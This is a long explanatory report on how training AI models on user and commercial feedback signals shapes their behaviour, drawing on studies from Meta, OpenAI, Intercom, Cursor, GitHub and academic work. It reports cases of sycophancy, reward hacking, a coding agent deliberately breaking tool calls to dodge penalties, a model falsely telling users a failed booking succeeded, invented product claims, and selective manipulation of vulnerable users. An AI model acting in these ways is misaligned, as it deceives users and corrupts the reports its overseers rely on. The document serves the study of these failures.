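| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The smaller rise in hearts is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to 19 percent. The interval for the larger rise is 19 to 37 percent. Hearts are so rare that even the larger rise added only about 280 per million messages. But everyone assigned to that version got the new style, including the great majority who never gave a heart.

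Han and colleagues report the drops in helpfulness as 4 and 16 percent. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model trained on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Under the standard formula, a reply that scores d higher than another wins the comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the reported scores are on that scale, the loss is real but smaller than "16 percent" may suggest. An annotator would prefer a typical reply from the version without hearts about 52 percent of the time against the 0.1 version and 56 percent against the 0.3 version.

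### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often ended a conversation by giving a heart, so hearts tended to go to farewells. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The user may have been grateful for the whole conversation, but the heart was recorded as feedback on the goodbye. The reward model learned this link, and training on its scores made the chatbot say goodbye more often.

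In one conversation with the 0.3 version, the user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye every time. Han and colleagues saw this kind of repetition mostly when a prompt was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Hearts had been chosen partly because they predicted retention, but training on them led the chatbot to end conversations early. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), by another Meta team, reports that users also tend to give thumbs-ups at farewells. That team decided against using such signals directly in reinforcement learning.

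Farewells account for little of the rise in hearts, though. If a goodbye doubles a message's chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes in the 0.3 version would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2 percent, while the total rise was 28 percent. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer tone. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

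The effects grew at different rates. Tripling the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly tripled the gain in hearts and more than tripled the loss in helpfulness, but about 60 percent of the increase in goodbyes had already appeared at 0.1. Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking in the 0.1 version, because it didn't repeat itself in the same obvious way. Yet it said "bye" in 2 percent of replies, nearly three times the 0.7 percent for the version without hearts. Someone reading transcripts would easily miss that increase.

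Safety violations rose by just over one percentage point in both versions. The reward model tended to penalize justified refusals because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to limit the problem.

The method of combining the rewards may have made the goodbyes worse. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model probably never scored the replies being trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not in the middle of one.

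A weight of 0.1, about 9 percent of the total, was enough to change the chatbot measurably. This was the smallest weight tested. The figure doesn't transfer directly to other companies, because the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the rewards and how a company combines them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update reached all ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025. It combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. OpenAI said each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added the reward signal based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

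A simple sum shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal pushes flattery down by 0.02 and three changes each push it up by 0.01. Any one change alone leaves a net push of −0.01, so flattery still declines, but all three together make the net push +0.01, so flattery grows. The argument that small signals add up applies here too, although these signals were a few deliberate changes made by one company.

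OpenAI also tests the combined model before launch, but none of its checks stopped the update:

- Its standard tests of skills such as math, coding and chat generally looked good, and none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- Its safety tests focused mainly on malicious users. A model that flatters a well-meaning user could pass them.
- Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about a change in tone.
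- In A/B tests, the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI gave the A/B results more weight than the doubts of testers who had used the model at length. But the A/B tests partly measured thumbs ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, so a good result was weak evidence that the training had worked as intended. Cursor's acceptance rate has the same problem, but OpenAI also had the testers' warning.

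*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), originally published in *The New York Times*, gives a fuller account of the decision, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested only the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

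Many users objected as soon as OpenAI released HH, in contrast to the A/B test results. The two measure different things, since someone comparing two replies can prefer the flattering one each time and still find a week of flattery unbearable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public statement on the problem, gives a similar explanation. The company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

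### What caused the flattery

OpenAI has not published the weight of the thumbs signal or the results of removing one change at a time. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, but their article doesn't explain how the teams ruled out the other changes.

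There were at least two other possible causes, one of which was ChatGPT's system prompt. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an OpenAI model designer who said that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. OpenAI changed the prompt on the Sunday night after the launch, before it began the full rollback, and says this mitigated much of the harm. This doesn't show that the old prompt had caused the problem, because a system prompt can partly offset behavior that came from training.

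OpenAI also said that it had seen users' stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. A later experiment makes a broad effect more plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rise was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, and only 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6. A profile of a different person made little difference.

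That experiment used invented users and did not test OpenAI's memory system. But it involved no retraining, so a change to memory could have made ChatGPT more agreeable even if the thumbs signal had no weight.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI rolled back to, called GG, was also sycophantic, so some of the flattery predated the April update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

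### User signals at OpenAI before and after the rollback

Those earlier versions had also learned from users. In its first statement, OpenAI said it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply its principles for their behavior. The April update therefore added a new reward signal to an existing practice.

A December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, as excerpted by the blogger ziyunli, reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. People involved in the training said that OpenAI called the approach LUPO internally, short for "local user preference optimization", and credited it with much of GPT-4o's success with users. But early versions trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff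 had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

As in Meta's result, users' choices made the chatbot more popular but not noticeably better at harder tasks. Such a signal is useful to a provider only if popularity is valuable in itself or if other rewards train the model to be accurate.

OpenAI remained interested in these signals after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In early December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that these signals include one-click feedback, that the approach had significantly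 increased daily users, and that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with its worst effects.

OpenAI's own tests give his view some support. GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies in 14.5 percent of cases and GPT-5 in fewer than 6 percent, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before Altman's memo, so the figures don't cover what followed the memo.

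Less is public about later models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It may have trained on ratings, or designers may have read the complaints and added a setting for tone. OpenAI did add such a setting. The reporting shows that OpenAI trained on user signals and that its chief executive wanted to make better use of them, but not how much weight those signals had in any model. None of it concerns data from API customers.

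### A weak preference can still matter

How much weight a feedback signal needs depends on how strongly it favors the behavior. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta measured how strongly three public collections of human preferences favor agreement with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for one of two answers, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did in 28 percent of comparisons, less in 20 percent and equally in the rest. The gap was about 9 percentage points. It was 11 points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries.

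Much of this preference was harmless, because people often favored agreement when the user was right. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, reward models usually favored correcting a user who was wrong. Neither result fits well with a broad claim that people simply like flattery. But there were some large exceptions to the average. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena rose to 23 points, while in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. Chatbot Arena's voters are closer to ChatGPT's users than paid annotators are, so the larger figure is probably the better guide to what a model would learn from thumbs ratings.

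Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a separate experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, in which an AI judge scored the replies. They did not train a model on the human preferences. The judge followed a rubric that emphasized either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. The researchers chose 20 values because they were likely to make a judge favor sycophantic replies.

After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9 percent for those trained on a neutral one. The gap between the opposing rubrics was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3 at the end. It was still growing when training stopped, so a weak bias in the reward can matter more the longer training runs. With 20 randomly chosen values,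 the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

Comparing this experiment with Meta's also shows that a signal's weight alone is a poor guide to how much it will change a model. Here the rubric supplied the whole reward, yet it raised inappropriate agreement by only 2 points over the neutral judge. Meta gave hearts about a tenth of the total weight, and goodbyes nearly tripled. The comparison is loose because the models and training methods differed, but saying "bye" is an easy change for a model to make, and it was clearly linked to the reward.

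The rubrics also show how a customer's grader could reward sycophancy unintentionally. The researchers had Claude Opus write each rubric from the name of the value, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric still instructed the judge to reward replies that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is factually wrong. If the shop asked a model to write a grader for "customer satisfaction", the grader could include a similar rule.

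### From hearts to resolved tickets

Much like a heart, a resolved ticket is a yes-or-no mark on one conversation, with no second reply for comparison. To test whether this makes a reward model much worse, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic, removed one reply from each pair, and labeled the other as good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3 percent less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on the full pairs. With more than 100,000 examples, the difference became marginal. If a provider had enough resolved marks, their crude form would not prevent it from learning from them.

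The problem with farewells would probably carry over too. Support chats that go well usually end politely, so a reward model trained on resolved tickets could learn to reward the polite ending. It might then favor replies that end the conversation before the buyer has asked about the voucher. Users of Meta's chatbot could ignore a premature goodbye, but in the shop it could close the ticket and so increase the reward.

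The warmer tone is less likely to carry over as strongly. Hearts rose most in companionship and role-playing, while many API requests are for something like a summary or a piece of code, where cheerfulness helps little. The shop, rather than the buyer, would also judge the responses. Neither case shows whether a habit learned from one product's users spreads to another product, because Meta ran its live tests on the same chatbot that had supplied the hearts, and the published accounts of the GPT-4o update concern ChatGPT.

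In both cases, the provider chose how much the feedback would count. Meta had the same million labeled replies for all three versions, and the replies had no effect when their weight was zero. A provider could likewise weight a small pool of API data heavily or ignore a large one, and its customers would have no way to tell which it had done.

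## Whether the signals track business results or real usefulness

A signal with enough weight to change a model can make it better or worse, depending on what the signal measures. In the blender conversation, the shop's metric is the share of tickets that close without a refund or a human agent. The buyer's approval is what the buyer expresses in the chat, here "ok, thanks". The buyer's interest is in how things actually turn out, which means getting a working blender or the money back.

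A reply explaining how to get a free lid could serve all three. An immediate refund would please the buyer but hurt the shop's metric. If the model confidently and wrongly told the buyer that the warranty doesn't cover lids, the buyer might thank it and the ticket might close, but the buyer would lose a free repair.

Companies have openly trained models on commercial targets in advertising, customer service and social chat, and a laboratory study has measured how such training affects honesty. Each of these models does a single kind of job, so they show what training on business signals can do to a model, but not how much opted-in API data has changed a general-purpose one.

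### Clicks pooled from many advertisers

The closest published case to summed business signals is AdLlama, a model that writes ads for Meta's Text Generation tool. The tool suggests variations on an advertiser's text, and the advertiser picks which ones to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained the model on click records from many advertisers' past campaigns.

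The records came from an older feature that let advertisers enter several human-written versions of the same ad. Jiang and colleagues formed about 7 million pairs of versions that differed only in their main text. In each pair, they marked the version with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) as the better one. A restaurant and an estate agent may get very different numbers of clicks, but the pairs show only which of each advertiser's own texts did better.

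A single pair of texts gives little information about which one is better. Jiang and colleagues required at least 2,000 views per text. If the true click-through rates were 3.3 and 3.1 percent, the better text would have the higher measured rate only about 64 percent of the time after 2,000 views each. The reward model they trained on the pairs picked the better text in about 57 percent of new pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

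Even this weak reward model changed how people responded to the ads. In a ten-week test with 34,849 US advertisers, Meta randomly gave some of them AdLlama and the rest a model trained only to imitate good examples. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7 percent, from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval for that increase from just under 1 percent to about 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations of their ads, so they seem to have liked its suggestions.

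This result is good evidence for part of the argument that small signals add up. A preference that was barely visible in any one comparison changed a shared model, which was then used by advertisers who had supplied little or no data. About 3,500 of the advertisers in the test had almost no history of running ads. But all the advertisers used the model for the same task, so it is unclear whether a preference learned from ads would carry over to other tasks.

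It is also unclear how much the advertisers gained. Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to train on. In their test they counted clicks, views, ads and variations, but not sales, so an ad that attracted curious people who bought nothing would count as a success. Clicks reveal even less about whether an ad benefits the person clicking, who hasn't seen the product yet. The researchers did not compare how accurate the two models' ads were.

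As Meta trained the model, the reward model's score kept rising, but after a certain number of steps the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version of the model, using a second reward model and a small test of human preferences. They suggest customer support as another use for their method, with resolution rates as the reward.

### One support model for many companies

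Intercom, now called Fin after its main product, has since done something very similar. It sells an AI agent that answers support questions for other companies. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), the agent was resolving almost 2 million issues a week when Intercom gave it a new model, Apex 1.0, in March 2026. VentureBeat reported that Intercom built Apex on an open-weight model, which it declined to name, using reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes".

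Apex resolved 73.1 percent of issues without a human agent, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1 percent. One large gaming company's resolution rate rose from 68 to 75 percent when it switched to Apex.

The company trained its current models, including Apex 2.0, on past conversations with Fin after removing identifying details. Fin automatically excludes clients with workspaces hosted in Europe or Australia, clients with a BAA (a contract for handling US health data), and clients it had already allowed to opt out. It apparently includes other clients' conversations by default.

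Fin's pool includes a record of how each conversation ended, which opted-in API traffic mostly lacks. In April 2026 the company opened its models to outside developers through an API, with contracts starting at $250,000 a year, according to Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*. A company that has never used the Fin agent can therefore now get a model shaped by other companies' support tickets.

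The results so far look good for the people asking the questions. Apex 2.0 gets 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and hallucinates, or makes things up, 16.5 percent less often. If training on resolutions had mainly taught the model to give convincing but made-up answers, hallucinations should have increased. But Apex 2.0 also has a stronger base model, so the clients' data may not explain all of the improvement.

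### What counts as a resolution

Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the person either confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second case an "assumed resolution". According to Intercom's help page, a reply such as "Ok thanks" is enough for a confirmed resolution. The blender buyer's conversation would therefore count as a confirmed resolution, and a conversation that a dissatisfied buyer ended by closing the window would count as an assumed one.

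Fin's revenue depends on the same mark, because the company charges clients $0.99 per resolution. At 2 million resolutions a week, that comes to about $100 million a year, roughly the recurring revenue Intercom reported for Fin in March 2026. The vendor and its client both want more resolutions, but the client also pays for those counted by mistake.

Some clients have complained about this. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* on Intercom's forum, bosbeest described employees who noticed a wrong answer and corrected it before the person could ask for a human. The system still counted the conversation as an assumed resolution. Replying to bosbeest in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom's staff confirmed that a conversation counts if the person gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help, even when an employee then steps in.

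Intercom deducts a resolution if the person later reopens the same conversation, but people may come back another way, such as by phone. The thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) is about whether any company checks for this. These posts show how the count can go wrong, but they don't measure how often that happens.

The effect on the model depends on which resolutions Fin's training rewards, which its product page doesn't specify. If half of the rewarded conversations were assumed resolutions, and a fifth of those had ended with an unhappy customer, one rewarded conversation in ten would be a failure. A model could learn to produce more of these failures if they had something in common, such as a reply that sounds final.

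Fin has a separate model that classifies people's replies as positive, negative or neither and detects when a conversation has ended. A general provider would have to make the same kind of guess from the next message in its pooled traffic. Fin AI Group also lists GRPO among its methods, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several new replies to the same message. Nobody has received those replies, so Fin may have to score them by predicting how people would react. The company reports confirmed resolutions for Apex 2.0, which suggests that it considers silence a weaker sign of success.

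### Training characters to keep people talking

Companies want people to keep talking and come back to social chat, whereas in customer support a conversation that ends early usually counts as a success. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta spent more than a year training models for social chat with this goal. The models play AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

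Meta built 15 versions, starting from its Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, and released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. It ran a week-long A/B test of each released version, measuring engagement breadth (how regularly people used the product that week) and engagement depth (how much they used it, if they used it at all). Seven of the eight raised both, breadth by up to 8.8 percent and depth by up to 19.4 percent.

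Each new version came out of the same loop:

1. Meta released a model and recorded its conversations with users.
2. It filtered the conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and limited each character to 3 percent of the sample so that popular ones didn't dominate.
3. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta trained its main reward model on these choices, and trained others to predict users' own reactions.
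4. Models wrote several replies to each sampled prompt. Meta fine-tuned the next version on the replies that scored highest, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.
5. After automated tests, Meta gave the new version to about 10 percent of users and compared their engagement with that of a control group.

In one A/B test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic had 10.6 percent higher engagement depth than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. A provider may therefore benefit more from a steady supply of customer traffic than from a large archive. Some gains did not come from training on feedback. In a separate test, letting users ask characters for images raised engagement breadth by 1.7 percent.

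The loop's main reward came from paid annotators. Meta asked them which reply was more engaging, not which was better for the user, so they were estimating the business metric. The use of annotators therefore may not count against the view that users' own feedback is the better target.

### Why Meta did not reward user signals directly

Meta tried to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It ended up using only continued conversations and thumbs-ups, and only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning. *CharacterFlywheel* judges such signals unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because of four biases:

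- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. The model that predicted thumbs-ups therefore preferred long answers to questions.
- Thumbs-ups often came at farewells, as mentioned earlier, so the signal favored flattery and goodbyes.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between, for example, romantic role-play and image requests. A model could predict the reaction from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
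- The models paid too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the quality of the latest reply.

Resolved tickets probably have similar biases. Asking which blender the buyer owns may be the model's most useful reply, but it doesn't resolve the ticket. A question about delivery times is also easier to resolve than a demand for a refund, whatever the model writes.

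Differences between types of conversation do less harm when training compares several replies to the same message, because they affect all the replies equally. They matter more when a provider selects whole conversations by outcome. A provider that kept only resolved tickets, for example, would end up with many questions about delivery and few difficult refunds.

Version 12 showed the risk of relying too much on a reward model. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. On prompts from internal testers, it did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In the A/B test, engagement depth was 2.9 percent lower and breadth was almost unchanged. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most versions.

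*CharacterFlywheel* concludes that the model had learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Meta now treats a large gap between the two scores as a warning and aims to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65 percent, ideally around 60. The next three versions raised engagement again.

The A/B test exposed the problem with version 12 because the reward had stopped tracking engagement. If the extra emojis had kept people chatting longer, the same test would have counted version 12 as a success, even if the longer chats did not serve users' interests.

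### What else changed in the characters

Some of the changes probably helped users. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent. Over the whole project, needless refusals on prompts from user traffic fell from more than 20 percent to less than 5, and the characters lectured people less. Users who created a character presumably wanted these changes. But Meta reports no measure of whether people who chatted more were better off for it.

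The models also became worse at other tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5 percent on a test of difficult math problems, compared with 68.0 percent for the Llama model it was based on. On a programming test, it scored 66.6 percent, compared with 86.0 for the Llama model. Its general knowledge score fell much less, from 83.6 to 79.5 percent. Engagement may not be the cause, since any heavy fine-tuning on casual chat might have had the same effect. Version 7 also predates the public launch, so large-scale user traffic had not yet influenced it.

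In another experiment directly relevant to pooled traffic, Meta removed emojis from the text before scoring it to stop the reward model from favoring them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes this to the practice prompts, which contained earlier replies whose style the model imitated. The reward model might also have favored the cheerful wording that often comes with emojis.

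If the first explanation is right, a model could pick up habits from customers' chats even if the provider didn't reward them. For example, if the provider used the shop's conversations only as practice prompts and scored the new replies by its own standards, the model would still see the shop's earlier replies in longer chats and might pick up some of their style.

### When approval rewards a false claim

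None of these companies reports testing whether its commercial target made the model deceive people more often. El and Zou tested this in simulated markets in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each read two messages and chose one.

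El and Zou fine-tuned the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred, much as a shop might train a model only on its resolved support tickets. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's reasons for its choices. They then had GPT-4o check 1,024 new messages per task for problems such as false claims about a product. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after training on both choices and reasons.

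| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging harmful behavior in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

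Most of the rates rose, but the increases are less dramatic than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside 14 percent more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained in different ways. The model with the 6.3-point sales gain, trained on choices alone, misrepresented products 5.7 percent more often than before. The other model's 14 percent increase amounts to about three more misleading pitches among the 1,024 tested.

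Sales and deception were also only loosely related. Both training methods made Qwen's pitches more misleading but barely increased sales. Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's posts, while it fell by more than a quarter in Llama's posts as they became more popular.

Some results changed when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of with biographies. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by an average of 18 and 19 percent respectively, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

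The rarer problems are also hard to measure. People checked only 20 examples for each problem. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest pitches, those errors could account for much of the misrepresentation in the table, and a check that small would probably miss them.

The commercial gain seems to be real. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained on choices and reasons. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the share the simulation had predicted. So training on simulated approval can win real people's approval, at least when they see only the text.

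That condition matters because the simulated buyers could not check claims. In one example, the trained model described a smartwatch case as soft silicone, a detail it had made up. A buyer choosing between two pitches might well prefer that one. El and Zou note that real users know other things about the world and can punish made-up details, which might reduce the problem. A shopper who receives a hard plastic case can return it, but the return would affect training only if the company linked it to the pitch. Similarly, the blender buyer may learn what the warranty covers months after the ticket has closed, and the company would have to link that discovery to the ticket.

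El and Zou had also instructed their models to stay truthful, but the problems still increased. In the inoculation experiments described earlier, instructing a model to show a bad habit helped keep the habit from spreading. Telling the model to avoid the habit doesn't give that protection, because it learns to do what earns the reward despite the instruction. A shop could create the same conflict between instruction and reward by telling its model to be honest while counting closed tickets. The instruction would not stop a provider that trained on those tickets from rewarding a false answer about the warranty.

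## Whether providers notice and correct unwanted effects

A provider that accidentally rewarded false answers about a warranty could notice the problem and fix it. Cursor and GitHub have described noticing and fixing such problems in their coding tools, and OpenAI's release notes record some quick corrections to its general models. A laboratory study with simulated users produced the failures that would be hardest to notice. None of this evidence involves opted-in API data.

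### How Composer avoided penalties

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole requests by reading files, changing them and running commands, whereas Tab only suggests the next edit. Cursor trains Composer on live use in the same kind of cycle as Tab, using billions of tokens of interactions per cycle. Cursor tests each new version, partly on its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. One cycle takes about five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues.

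Composer sometimes produced an invalid tool call, such as a garbled request to read a file. Cursor originally discarded these examples, which created a loophole. Suppose a good result earns 1, a bad result earns −1, and a discarded one counts for nothing. If the model has a probability p of succeeding at a task, an honest attempt earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so on hard tasks the model scores higher by breaking the tool call. Composer learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad results. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, so an honest attempt could never score lower.

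Tab also scores zero when it suggests nothing, but Cursor intended that, whereas Composer's zero was a side effect of cleaning the data. A provider that repeatedly trained on customers' traffic and dropped malformed conversations each time could create a similar loophole.

Composer also learned to ask too many questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, and it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate, though it doesn't describe the new formula.

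Some measures of success would have improved while this was happening, because a model that edits only when it is sure to be right will have a larger share of its edits kept. In an A/B test of changes to Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how many edits each version made, so extra caution could explain part of the rise in kept edits. The drop in complaints is some evidence against this explanation, since a programmer who wanted code and got a question would often complain.

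The short cycle lets Cursor replace a bad version on the same day, but it also makes problems that take time to appear harder to trace. If a bug surfaces after a week, Cursor, at its fastest pace, has already replaced the version that caused it more than 30 times.

### Copilot's short suggestions and long comments

GitHub optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. The company later realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, and developers told it that the metric didn't reflect their needs. GitHub therefore began to optimize for other measures too, including the number of characters that developers accept and keep.

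The two metrics can rank the same suggestions differently. If developers accept a 20-character suggestion 40 percent of the time and a 100-character suggestion 25 percent of the time, the short one has the higher acceptance rate, but the long one adds more characters on average (25 versus 8).

A measure that counts characters can favor longer suggestions even when they aren't more useful. An early version of the new Copilot model produced completions that were too long and had too many comments, which are notes that don't affect what the code does. GitHub calls this reward hacking and responded by penalizing unnecessary comments, but it doesn't say which part of the reward caused the problem.

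With the finished model, developers accepted suggestions at a 12 percent higher rate and kept 20 percent more accepted characters. These gains don't show how much the additional metrics helped, because GitHub had also changed the training data and cut the delay before a suggestion by 35 percent. A faster suggestion is more likely to appear before the programmer has typed the line.

Before launching a new model, GitHub checks whether the completed code builds and passes tests, has another language model score the suggestions, asks developers and programming-language experts for their impressions, and runs A/B tests. The language model scores quality, relevance and helpfulness, which GitHub also rewards in reinforcement learning, so the experts and the code tests are more likely than these scores to expose a flaw in the reward.

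### Misleading only the vulnerable

Composer's questions and Copilot's comments appeared in ordinary use, so Cursor and GitHub could find them by looking at typical responses. Williams and Carroll studied what happens when a model can get more reward by treating a few users badly.

Williams and Carroll started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B and had it talk to users simulated by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model toward the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the result until the ratings stopped rising. They used four situations, and at first all the simulated users gave ratings that a model could exploit.

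| Situation | What raised the ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats about a harmful urge | Supporting the urge | To encourage it, including theft and drug use |
| Bookings with a tool that always failed | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A user who tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
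| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It consistently carried over to other topics in the same situation, and often to other situations. This supports the premise that a habit learned from one group of customers can spread to others, at least in a small model under heavy optimization.

Williams and Carroll then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. These users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles were of independent people who rated sound advice more highly. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

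A majority of sensible users doesn't prevent this, because the model can tell the groups apart. Let f be the share of vulnerable users, g the extra reward for encouraging one of them, and h the reward lost by encouraging anyone else. A model that treats everyone alike gains from encouragement only if

f × g > (1 − f) × h

If f is 2 percent, g would have to be more than 49 times h. A model that recognizes the vulnerable users can encourage only them, which gains f × g and loses nothing, so the net gain is positive however small f is.

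For the same reason, the earlier argument that customers' differences cancel out in a pool holds only if the model responds to all customers in the same way. The shop's system prompt identifies it as a shop in every conversation, so a model trained on pooled outcomes could learn one set of habits for shops and another for hospitals.

The selection of conversations may have made targeting easier to learn. Only a sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-ups, so the vulnerable 2 percent could in principle have supplied nearly a third of those thumbs-ups. Real ratings are also selective, because few people leave any.

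The model didn't need to read that a user was gullible. In follow-up experiments, half the users were vulnerable:

- When the only visible difference was the user's favorite color, the model learned the harmful behavior faster than before. Williams and Carroll suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
- When the profiles were gone and the messages gave only faint clues, the model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but managed it after two.
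- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

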